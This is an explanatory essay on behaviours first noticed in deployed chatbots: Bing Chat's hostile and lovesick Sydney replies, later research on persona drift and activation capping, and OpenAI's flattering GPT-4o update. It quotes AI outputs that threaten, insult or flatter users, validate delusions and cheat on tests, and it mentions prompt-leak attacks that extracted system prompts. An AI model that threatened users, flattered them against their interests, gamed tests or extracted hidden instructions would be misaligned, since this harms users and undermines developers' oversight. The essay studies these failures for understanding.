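# Behaviors First Noticed in Deployed AI Models and the Research They Started

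## What does it mean to discover a behavior in a deployed model?

Large language models, which are programs that read and write text, have become ordinary consumer products since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some of the best-known findings about how they misbehave began with people who were simply using them. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that it could turn hostile. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Programmers have complained that coding assistants cheat on the tests meant to check their work.

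A deployed model is a model that people outside its developer can use, together with the product built around it, including the app, the instructions the developer adds and the memory of earlier chats. A field observation is a behavior that someone notices in ordinary use of such a model rather than in a planned test. It may be the first sign of something important, or it may be a fluke, a joke or a misreading. To tell which, one has to know roughly how these products are made, because a behavior can arise at several stages.

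### How a chat model is made and released

The developer starts with a neural network, a program whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights, and trains it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes the resulting skills by hand; according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, the network learns its own patterns from the data. So when a model does something strange, usually no single line of code explains it.

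A model at this stage can continue any text, whether it is a recipe or an insult. Post-training, the training that follows text prediction, shapes how it answers and acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem (a developer's published account of what went wrong and why), describes the procedure. The model first learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people and other models. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, the system scores them, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Training uses several of these scores, called reward signals, at once. They measure whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

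The weight given to each signal matters as much as the choice of signals. In the simplest version, the total reward is a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ and so on, where each r is a score and each w is its weight. For example, a blunt reply might score 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for being liked, while a pleasant one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 on correctness and 0.2 on being liked, the blunt reply wins by 0.80 to 0.66. With equal weights, the pleasant reply wins by 0.75 to 0.65, so training pushes towards a less accurate model even though nobody asked for one.

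The developer places a system prompt, a set of instructions that users normally do not see, before every conversation. Changing it takes minutes and requires no training, which is why OpenAI changed it first when it wanted to reduce its model's flattery in April 2025. Programmers can also use many models through a programming interface (API), where they write their own system prompt. The same model may therefore behave differently in the app and through the API.

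OpenAI lists several kinds of tests that it runs before releasing a model. It tests the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding and chat, runs safety evaluations focused mostly on malicious users, and has experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it feels, which is informally called a "vibe check". For its most capable models, it adds red teaming, in which people deliberately attack the system. Finally, it runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version while the rest keep the old one, and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Because the public is already using the new version during the A/B test, the line between "before release" and "after" is not entirely sharp.

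The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on pre-release tests do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world. One reason is that a test contains only the questions somebody thought of asking. Another is that models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use, which makes their behavior in tests a less reliable guide to their behavior after release.

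A deployed model can also keep changing after its release. In the year or so after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI issued five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT, all under the same product name. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected people to find the change subtle. In a thread on the company's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user asked when anyone would get "an actual understanding of the day-to-day difference in the model". These changes also affect research, because someone who wants to check a report from last month may no longer have access to the model it describes.

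### Who can notice, and what they can see

Users are the largest group of observers, numbering almost a billion according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They see the whole conversation and know what they wanted from it. They can notice things that no test question covers, such as a change of tone in a model they have talked to every day for months. But they do not normally see the system prompt, may not know which version they have or whether they are part of an A/B test, and cannot tell how many other people got the same reply.

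Journalists can collect accounts from many users, question the company, and spend hours in one conversation to see where it leads. But the accounts that reach them have already been selected for strangeness, and journalists select for it again when they choose what to print. The developer's staff are better placed to explain a behavior because they can check what changed in the last update, read the system prompt, and send the same request to the older version. But there are few of them, and knowing how the designers meant people to use the product makes it harder for them to notice problems that come from using it some other way.

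The developer's usage data covers every user but includes little detail about each one. It can show that thumbs-up ratings rose after an update, but not, by itself, whether people liked the answers because they were right or because they were nice, since both produce the same rating. Conversation logs contain far more detail, but the developer needs permission to search them and has to know what to search for. Researchers outside the company tend to study the behavior later, often through the API, where they can repeat a request hundreds of times but may be missing whatever the app adds.

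### From report to knowledge in five steps

Suppose a company releases a general chat model and people start complaining that it keeps bringing up poisonous mushrooms.

1. The first step is an anecdote. A cook asks for a mushroom soup, gets three paragraphs about liver failure, and posts a screenshot.
2. Next comes a repeatable phenomenon. Other people send requests for mushroom dishes in fresh conversations, from different accounts and on different days, and keep count. The warning turns up in 40 of 100.
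3. Then a controlled study, which varies one factor, holds the others fixed and compares the results. A researcher takes one dated version of the model through the API and sends the same request 200 times with the word "wild" before "mushrooms" and 200 times without it. The warning appears 150 times with the word and 6 times without.
4. The fourth step is a cause. The study has shown what in the request sets off the warning, and nothing yet about why the model reacts that way. The app's system prompt cannot be necessary, since the study ran without it. The developer suspects a new reward signal for safety advice, retrains the model without that signal and with everything else unchanged, and the warnings vanish.
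5. Last comes a standing test. The developer adds a few hundred cooking requests to the checks it runs before every release, with a ceiling on the share that may draw a warning.

The fourth step is the hardest for outsiders, who can rarely retrain a company's model. It is also easy to assume that a fix reveals the cause. A line in the system prompt telling the model to stop warning cooks might work without explaining where the warnings came from. The steps also don't always come in this order. A standing test needs a good measure of the behavior but not an explanation. OpenAI, for example, was already building tests for sycophancy (excessively agreeing with, praising or validating the user) into its release process while it still called its account of the faulty update an early assessment.

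### Why one screenshot is data and not yet a phenomenon

In *Saving the Phenomena*, the philosophers Bogen and Woodward (1988) distinguish data from phenomena, which helps describe the gap between the first two steps. One of their examples is the melting point of lead. An experimenter takes a series of thermometer readings, which scatter because each depends on factors such as the purity of the sample, the workings of the thermometer, and the moment the observer notices the melting. The readings are data. The melting point, about 327 degrees Celsius, is the phenomenon, and the experimenter estimates it from the mean of the readings. A theory of metals can explain why lead melts near 327 degrees, but not why one particular reading came out a little high. Data are specific to the setting that produced them, whereas phenomena have "stable, repeatable characteristics" that quite different procedures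 can detect.

A screenshot shows one sample of a model's behavior. That behavior depends on the model's tendencies, but also on earlier messages the screenshot leaves out, the stored memory of past chats, the system prompt that day, and chance. A chat model normally picks each next word partly at random, so the same request can bring different replies.

The comparison with lead fails in one respect, because thermometer readings vary by error around a single true value, while the variation in a model's replies is part of what we want to know. The phenomenon is therefore usually a rate under stated conditions. If k of n independent trials show the behavior, the estimated rate is p = k/n, with a standard error (roughly, the typical distance of such an estimate from the truth) of √(p(1−p)/n). For example, 40 mushroom warnings in 100 trials give an estimated rate of 40 percent, with a standard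 error of about 5 percentage points. A single screenshot of the behavior would give a rate of 100 percent with a standard error of zero, which is absurd, since one trial is little evidence about a rate.

Posted screenshots are also not a random sample of a model's replies. If a billion people each send one message a day, and a model produces some bizarre reply once in ten million messages, about a hundred people will see it each day, and only one of them has to post it for it to become famous.

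An effect that appears in only one very specific body of data is suspect, because it may be an artifact of the method. Bogen and Woodward give the example of the search for weak neutral currents, a kind of interaction between subatomic particles. One laboratory had about 290,000 photographs of particle tracks and took roughly 100 of them as evidence, while another used electronic detectors, which produced entirely different records. The agreement between them was important evidence that the effect was real. For chat models, the corresponding check is to change the wording, the account, the access mode and the person who judges the replies. However, failing to find the behavior through the API does not refute a user who saw it in the app, since the app's system prompt or memory may be producing it.

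A user's questions may also produce the behavior the user reports. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers recorded the most impressive things their animals signed, such as the chimpanzee Washoe's "water bird" on first seeing a swan, but did not ask how often such combinations would occur by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every exchange between his chimpanzee Nim and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without knowing it. The paper criticizes research on whether AI systems covertly pursue their own goals, but its warning about anecdotes applies equally to behaviors noticed in deployed models. Someone who asks a chatbot a series of leading questions about its secret feelings and posts only the last answer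 is prompting it much as Nim's trainers prompted him.

Even a single anecdote, if the exchange is authentic, proves that a model can produce a certain reply. If the reply is dangerous, that may be all a developer needs to know before acting. But one exchange doesn't establish the model's propensity, meaning how readily it behaves that way and when.

### Experiments without a theory

A well-designed controlled study of a recurring behavior requires some idea of which factor to vary, and at first researchers may have none. Steinle (1997), in *Entering New Fields*, called work in this situation exploratory experimentation. Researchers vary the conditions to find regularities when they have no theory to test and perhaps not even suitable concepts.

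*Exploratory Experimentation* (Ribe and Steinle, 2002) describes how the inventor Edwin Land's work on color vision began with such a surprise. Land projected two black-and-white transparencies of the same scene on top of each other, one in red light and one in ordinary lamplight. By the accepted theory, the screen should have shown shades of pink, but observers saw nearly the full colors of the scene. Land ran 22 variations of the experiment rather than starting with a rival theory. He changed the room light, beam strength, filters and image size, among other things. The colors hardly changed, and they appeared at once, which ruled out slow adaptation of the eye.

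Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, finds four features in Steinle's account. The experimenter varies the conditions systematically, looks for if-then regularities, revises old concepts or forms new ones where the regularities require it, and tries to find the simplest arrangement that still shows the effect. For the mushroom warnings, this would mean trying other dishes, other risky foods, other languages, and both short and long conversations, until she finds that a one-line request with the word "wild" is enough to produce the warning. The work is still exploratory even though she knows from the start what she is looking for. Elliott makes this argument about toxicology, where researchers know that they are looking for harm but not which properties of a particle will predict it.

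The history of electromagnetism suggests that researchers may need new concepts even when an effect is easy to repeat. In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted announced that an electric current affects a compass needle, and researchers across Europe repeated the effect without trouble. In *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation* (2016), Steinle describes how they then struggled to say what they had seen. Their existing ideas of attraction and repulsion did not fit, and describing a battery, a wire and a needle could take half a page. Similarly, when users complain that a chatbot "has become weird", the behavior can be repeatable but the complaint too vague to measure, because nobody has settled which replies count as weird.

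Some scientists use "exploratory" as a euphemism for searching through data after the fact until a pattern appears. Feest and Devezer (2025) object to this usage in *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)* and describe exploration as a planned, systematic mapping of unknown ground. By that standard, scrolling through a thousand posts and publishing the ten oddest replies is not exploration. Mapping may even have to come before replication. *Minimum Viable Experiment to Replicate* argues that most reported experiments are not ready to be replicated because nobody yet knows which of their conditions matter. This seems even more likely for a field observation, since many of its conditions are hidden.

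### First noticed in use, or first made public in use

People often say that users "discovered" a behavior, which can mean two things. A behavior is first noticed in use if nobody had seen it before release. It is first made public in use if the developer's staff or some researchers had already seen it, or something close to it, and everyone else learned of it from the product. For example, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported before the launch of the GPT-4o update that the model's behavior felt slightly off. Summerfield and colleagues point to a large literature on AI systems that exploit badly specified goals, so at least the general pattern behind test cheating was already known.

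The remedy depends on whether anyone had noticed the behavior earlier. If nobody had, testing needs to be broader. If somebody had, more tests might have changed little, and it is more useful to examine what the developer did with the warning. Anyone can date a public post, but showing that nobody had noticed a behavior earlier requires the developer's internal records, and outsiders mostly see only the records the developer chooses to publish.

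## What happened with Bing Chat, and what have later experiments explained?

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft (2023) opened a preview of a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chat feature that ran on an OpenAI model. Within ten days, testers published conversations in which the chatbot insulted them, threatened them or declared its love, and Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges. Researchers now call this kind of change persona drift, in which a model moves away from the assistant character its developer trained it to have during a conversation.

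### From a forum complaint to a five-turn limit

The earliest known complaint about Bing Chat came before its launch. On November 23, 2022, a week before ChatGPT appeared, a user in India named Deepa Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had become rude after Gupta compared it to a robot. When Gupta threatened to report the chatbot, it replied that no one would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed" (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). Simon Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, quotes another of its replies: "I am perfect and superior." Mollman could not verify the exchange, but it resembles what other people saw in February 2023.

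A Microsoft spokesperson later confirmed that "Sydney" was an old codename for a chat feature that the company had begun testing in India in late 2020, using earlier models. Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive working on Bing, wrote on Twitter that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". (A commenter collected his tweets under *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a February 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong.) But Gupta had posted exactly this type of feedback on Microsoft's own site in November, three months before nearly everyone else learned of the behavior. The service representative who replied apparently had no idea what was going on.

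Two days after the launch, Willison published part of what seemed to be Bing's system prompt. Kevin Liu, a student, had obtained it with a prompt leak attack, which is a message that gets a model to repeat hidden text. The instructions referred to the chatbot as Sydney, forbade it to disclose that name, and described its rules as "confidential and permanent". People on LessWrong disagreed about how much of the text was real. One commenter, who had extracted it many times, thought it was mostly genuine. Another pointed out that a model can invent plausible rules, and that some of the leaked ones mentioned abilities Bing could not have had.

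Hostile conversations then began to appear. Marvin von Hagen had posted Bing's rules on Twitter, and Bing found this through a web search. One of its replies was "My rules are more important than not harming you", as quoted in *AI #1*, a newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz from that month. When another user asked where to see the new *Avatar* film, Bing insisted that it was still 2022 and that the film had not come out, and called the user "unreasonable and stubborn" for disagreeing, according to Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior*. It also compared the reporter Matt O'Brien to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, as he described in WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’*.

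The most famous conversation took place on the evening of February 14, when Roose, a technology columnist for *The New York Times*, talked to Bing for two hours. He described it in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), and the newspaper published the whole transcript.

Roose sent 61 messages. For the first fourteen, Bing was chatty and mostly cheerful. In his fifteenth, Roose brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a person that holds repressed desires, and Bing replied that it didn't know whether it had one. In the sixteenth, he asked it to imagine that it did and to be "as unfiltered as possible". Bing first warned that this was "just an experiment", then wrote "I want to be free" and "I want to be alive". He then asked several times for destructive fantasies, and a safety filter deleted some of the answers. At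 message 27 Bing called him pushy and manipulative, and at 28 it asked him to leave it alone. He apologized, and at message 30 they agreed to be friends.

In message 42 Roose told Bing that he trusted and liked it, and in message 43 he asked it for a secret. In message 44 it replied that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. Over the next fourteen messages he tried to change the subject to its new responsibilities, movies and programming languages, but each time Bing returned to love. Then he asked it to switch to search mode and help him buy a rake. Bing searched the web and gave him ordinary advice about handles and lawn debris, but two messages later it was talking about love again.

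Microsoft gave its explanation the following night, before Roose's column appeared, according to GeekWire. In *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, the company wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone that Microsoft had not designed. Microsoft thought that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. It added that most users would never see this because it took a lot of prompting.

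Microsoft announced a limit on conversation length in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* on February 17, a date that OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) confirms. After five turns, each consisting of a question and a reply, the user now had to clear the conversation and start again. According to Microsoft's data, only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Roose's had 122, counting both sides. Microsoft later raised the limit in steps to 15 turns, as Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* reports. The limit could not show why Bing had misbehaved, because shortening conversations would reduce the effect of every cause that people were then proposing.

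### Four explanations and what each predicts

The simplest explanation is that long conversations confuse the model. If so, forty questions about gardening should end about as badly as forty questions about its feelings, and short conversations should be safe whatever their subject. Roose's transcript fits this explanation closely, because the first alarming reply came at message 16, just past Microsoft's figure of 15. But Roose also asked Bing to drop its filters in that message, so either the length or the request could have caused the reply.

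The second explanation is that users provoked the model. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that the further one teases a model "down a hallucinatory path", the further it gets from reality. If so, the model's tone should follow the user's, and ordinary users should not encounter this behavior. Much of Roose's conversation also fits this explanation, since he asked for dark fantasies and Bing supplied them. But Bing professed its love for him without being asked, and continued after he asked it to stop. The *Avatar* user's only provocation was apparently insisting on the date.

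Other people suspected that Microsoft had skipped part of post-training. Gary Marcus pointed out, in a column that Communications of the ACM republished, that ChatGPT also ran on OpenAI technology but tended not to do such things unless users tricked it. In the LessWrong discussion, the writer Gwern Branwen proposed that Bing's model had learned to imitate sample dialogues but had never gone through reinforcement learning based on people's ratings. Such a model should keep the habits of a pure text predictor, such as repeating itself, and Bing did repeat itself. Of its 15 replies from its declaration of love until Roose asked about a rake, 14 ended with the same three questions, asking whether Roose believed it, trusted it and liked it.

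Microsoft later confirmed that Bing ran on an early version of GPT-4. Branwen also quoted a report in *The Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the model needed more training to reduce "inaccurate or bizarre responses". Branwen considered the theory confirmed. I am less confident, because the warning does not show which training step was missing or that including it would have prevented the tirades.

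Evan Hubinger, the safety researcher who started the discussion, was also surprised at how bad the fine-tuning appeared to be, but he raised the more worrying possibility that Bing's model might be larger than ChatGPT's and that such behavior might be harder to remove from larger models. Both explanations predict that Bing would behave worse than ChatGPT, but they differ on what would happen once the larger model was fully trained. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after months of further training, and it did not become known for outbursts like Bing's. This somewhat supports Branwen's explanation, although GPT-4 in ChatGPT also had different instructions and no search results to read.

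The fourth explanation is that the model was playing a character. In *Simulators*, a September 2022 essay, the pseudonymous researcher janus argued that we should not identify a text-predicting model with any of the characters it produces. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics and the characters to things that move according to them. The model continues a text with whatever character the text implies, and the helpful assistant is only one of these. A conversation about a chatbot with a secret name, permanent rules and a shadow self reads like science fiction, so the model may have continued it as science fiction. Roose wondered whether it was drawing on novels in which an AI seduces a human.

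Bing's web access could have strengthened the effect. Once people had written about Sydney, a search could add descriptions of a hostile Sydney to the model's context, which would make the model even more likely to continue in that style.

Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect*, from March 2023, adds a reason to expect a bad character in particular. (Waluigi is the villainous counterpart of Luigi, a hero in Nintendo's video games.) Nardo argued that training a model to have a good property makes it easier to get the opposite. In the texts models learn from, strict rules often appear in stories where somebody breaks them. Also, once a text has described a character in detail, specifying the opposite character takes few extra words.

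Nardo also argued that the change goes mostly one way. A villain may be polite for a while, so polite replies don't rule one out, but a helpful assistant would never threaten the user, so one threat rules out the assistant. If each turn brings a 2 percent chance of switching to the villain and no chance of switching back, the chance that the villain has appeared after n turns is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 10 percent after 5 turns and 64 percent after 50. On this account, longer conversations are more dangerous even if the model isn't confused. Nardo thought the published Bing examples supported the one-way claim, since the chatbot turned rude in them and never became polite again. But in Roose's transcript, it went from asking him to leave it alone to asking his forgiveness in a single message.

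### Measuring distance from the assistant

Testing these ideas is easier with a measure of how far a model has moved from its assistant character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built one from the internal activity of three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

They began with a list of 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive, and had another model write five system prompts for each. The model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, such as what it thought of people who take credit for others' work, giving 1,200 answers per role. A second model judged how fully each answer played the role, and the researchers dropped the answers that didn't play it.

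As a model writes, each layer of its network represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers averaged the activations over each role's answers to get one point per role. They did the same for the default Assistant, their name for the model answering as itself. Then they looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, roles such as the bard and the ghost were at one end and roles such as the reviewer and the consultant were at the other, with the default Assistant almost at the consultant's end.

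The Assistant Axis is a direction close to this one, and the calculation is a subtraction:

v = (average activation of the default Assistant) − (average activation of the fully played roles)

A reply's position is its projection onto this axis, ⟨h, v⟩, where h is the reply's activation. A high value means the model is close to its usual assistant persona.

The researchers then changed the activations to see whether the axis affects behavior. When they gave Qwen the role of an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the company that developed it. After they shifted its activations away from the Assistant end of the axis, it described being born in São Paulo. A larger shift made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style.

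They also pushed two models that had not been post-trained. When pushed towards the Assistant end, these models described helpful work, such as that of therapists and consultants, more often and religious purposes less often. This fits janus's picture rather well, because it suggests that post-training selects and adapts characters the model had already learned from text.

### Does length cause the drift?

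To study conversations, the researchers had three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play the users. The conversations covered coding, writing, the philosophy of AI, and emotional problems of the kind people take to a therapist. For each subject, the researchers invented five users with 20 topics each, which made 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed within the Assistant's range in coding and writing but drifted far from it in the therapy and philosophy conversations, whichever model played the user.

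Conversations of similar length turned out very differently depending on their subject, which is evidence against the simplest version of the length explanation.

Lu and colleagues also converted 15,000 individual user messages into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and used these to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis. The predictions accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply's position. The researchers concluded that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position.

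The content of the latest message would predict the model's position much less well if each additional turn weakened the assistant character by itself. Earlier messages may still matter, because a message about grief usually comes from a conversation about grief and so partly identifies the whole conversation. The regressions also used only the message as a predictor and did not compare it with the number of turns or the model's earlier position. Length can still matter indirectly, by giving a user time to reach the messages that cause drift.

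Those messages included emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature or describe what it experiences. Requests for checklists, explanations and edits kept the model near the Assistant end. Roose sent many messages of the first kind and almost none of the second. Bing went back to being a search assistant when he asked for a rake, much as this finding would suggest. But when he asked about programming languages one message earlier, Bing listed Python, C++ and Java and then complained that it did not know the language of love. Earlier text in the conversation therefore seems to have affected Bing more than it affected the three models in the study.

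### Holding a model in place

The researchers tested whether drift away from the Assistant end of the axis goes with more compliance with harmful requests. They gave Qwen a role in the first turn and a harmful request in the second. The further its first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often it complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance did not fully explain compliance, since Qwen complied more often as a demon than as an angel, although both roles are about equally far from the Assistant.

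They then tried to prevent the movement with a method they call activation capping. While the model writes, the program applies this rule to its activations in several layers:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If a reply's position is 7, the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. If the position is 2, the minimum of −3 and 0 is −3, so the rule adds 3v and moves the position up to 5. The researchers set τ near the default Assistant's average position.

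In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 percent on 1,100 prompts that told the model to play somebody willing to help with harm. (Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, puts the reduction at roughly 50 percent in its summary.) Capping did not lower scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. These prompts do not measure how much capping helps when an ordinary conversation goes wrong.

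There are only a few case studies of that. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen hedged about its consciousness and stopped encouraging the delusion. In another, the first message told Qwen to act as an insider-trading broker, and a series of ordinary how-to questions then brought it back towards the Assistant. After that, it refused a request about fake passports in half of the samples. This recovery counts against Nardo's claim that the change is one-way.

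Capping shows that position on the axis helps produce bad replies in these models. It provides less evidence about what moved them there, because the rule pushes them back regardless of the reason. The experiments also differed greatly from Bing's deployment. None of the three models was a leading model or had access to live search results, and simulated users may not write as people do. The conversations also stopped at 15 turns, the point at which Microsoft said Bing's problems began.

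### Much longer sessions, with real users

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, studied far longer sessions. They collected 57 real sessions between people and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, some with more than 2,000 user messages. At various points they copied the session so far, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what the model's favorite programming language was, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the rest of the session. In a fresh chat, a model might reply that it has no preferences, but after hours of coding it might say Python and explain why.

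For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length and number of turns. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual assistant. The drift is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session, so a positive number means that the session's content made the answers sound less like the usual assistant, beyond any effect of its length.

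In a test using one long session, 17 of 23 models from ten organizations showed a gap of at least 0.30 points. The gap was present at the earliest points measured and did not grow steadily. It also persisted through compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of a session with a summary. The average change across 169 compactions was only 0.03 points. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had a similar effect. These results count against gradual confusion as the explanation and suggest that real working text sets a tone early on, which the model then keeps.

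The size of the effect is much less certain. The main judge's scores showed an average gap of 0.165 points across 57 sessions, but when the researchers used judges from five model families, some of the averages had opposite signs. Newer models also differ widely. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, while GPT-6 had almost none.

This result and Lu and colleagues' finding that coding kept models in character can both be true, because the two studies measure different things. Admitting to a favorite programming language is only a small change in manner, and the model still answered questions about its identity almost normally. When Ding and colleagues pushed activations along one axis they had tested, they could not reproduce the change in scores. So "persona drift" may refer to at least two effects, and only the one in *The Assistant Axis* has much to do with hostility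 or declarations of love.

### What this means for Bing

Later experiments have most weakened the idea that conversation length alone caused the behavior. Both studies compared conversations of similar length and found that the content made the difference, although neither tested 44 turns of intimate conversation with a chatbot. Microsoft's five-message cap was still a sensible precaution, because Roose could hardly have moved from small talk to the shadow self to a secret in so few messages.

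Later experiments support a milder version of Microsoft's explanation that users provoked the model. Simulated users could provoke it just by being upset or by repeatedly asking what it really was, even if they weren't hostile or seeking a bad reply. This makes it harder to blame users, and it doesn't explain the *Avatar* quarrel, which began with a question about film times.

The role-play explanation has gained the most support, because researchers can now locate the Assistant among the other characters inside a model and change the model's behavior by moving it toward or away from the Assistant. Nardo's more specific claims have less support, because the characters far from the Assistant are often harmless and models can return from them.

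Neither study tested incomplete post-training. Researchers could do so by giving copies of an open-weight model different amounts of reinforcement learning and then running the same conversations with each. If the less trained copies drifted further and had more trouble coming back, Branwen's explanation would look much stronger, and it might also explain why Bing would not drop the subject of love. It would also be compatible with role-play, since weak training could be why the model slipped into other characters so easily.

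Even that experiment would only show what could have happened with Bing. Outsiders no longer have the original model, and Microsoft has not published its full training procedure or the exact text the model received in each conversation, including search results. They therefore cannot change one factor in Roose's conversation and see whether Sydney still declares its love.

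## How did a flattering ChatGPT update get past its tests?

OpenAI has published far more about its faulty GPT-4o update than Microsoft did about Bing. It released a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, on April 29, 2025, and the longer post-mortem on May 2. In November, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) added employees' recollections, after *The New York Times* had interviewed more than 40 current and former staff.

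### From launch to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update improved memory and problem-solving in science, and made "subtle changes" to how the model responded.

Users complained at once. On Friday someone on X wrote that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately", and Altman agreed and promised to fix it, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes a conversation posted on Reddit in which the model praised a joke plan to sell "shit on a stick" as genius; the user said the model had also recommended investing $30,000. Another user claimed to be both "god"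 and a "prophet", and the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman pulls the plug on ChatGPT-4o's sycophantic update*.

Some users wrote these prompts to catch the model flattering them. The user who asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" was mocking the model, which answered that the idea "has potential". Such prompts are a fair test in one way, because everyone knows what an honest adviser would say about a deliberately terrible idea. But they don't show how often the model flattered people who asked in earnest.

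By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Outsiders briefly blamed the old system prompt for the flattery. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) compared the text from before and after the change, which a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted. The old prompt told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one told it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, had written that the original system message "had unintended behavior effects", so Willison concluded that the old line was the cause. OpenAI later denied this, and other observers reported that the line had been there for much longer. According to The Decoder (2025), Mikhail Parakhin,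 who had worked on Bing at Microsoft, argued that a prompt cannot simply switch off a habit that training has built into the weights.

### How good changes can combine badly

In its first account, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the post-mortem, it explained that the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

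An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal. A flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward is again a weighted sum, R = (1 − w)m + wt, where m is the main score, t is the thumbs score and w is the weight on the thumbs score. The flattering reply earns the higher reward only if w is above 1/3.

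Suppose one team adds the thumbs signal with a share of 0.25, which is safely below a third. Another team thinks the model is needlessly discouraging and makes the main signal more lenient, which raises the flattering reply's score on it from 0.6 to 0.7.

| Changes made | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| Thumbs signal only | 0.725 | 0.675 |
| Lenient main signal only | 0.800 | 0.700 |
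| Both | 0.725 | 0.750 |

Each team would find that the honest reply still scores higher, and only the combined version would flatter users. These numbers are illustrative because OpenAI has not published its real weights.

Meta tested part of this mechanism in an experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from Meta's chatbot would receive a heart emoji, which users give to about one reply in a thousand. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on this signal (0, 0.1 or 0.3). The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

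In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7 percent with the smaller weight and 28 percent with the larger one, while average helpfulness scores fell by 4 and 16 percent, respectively. The chatbot also became more cheerful and said goodbye more often. The word "bye" appeared in 0.72 percent of the original version's replies and 2.8 percent of the most heavily optimized version's, sometimes in reply to gibberish. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the reward model had learned to favor goodbyes.

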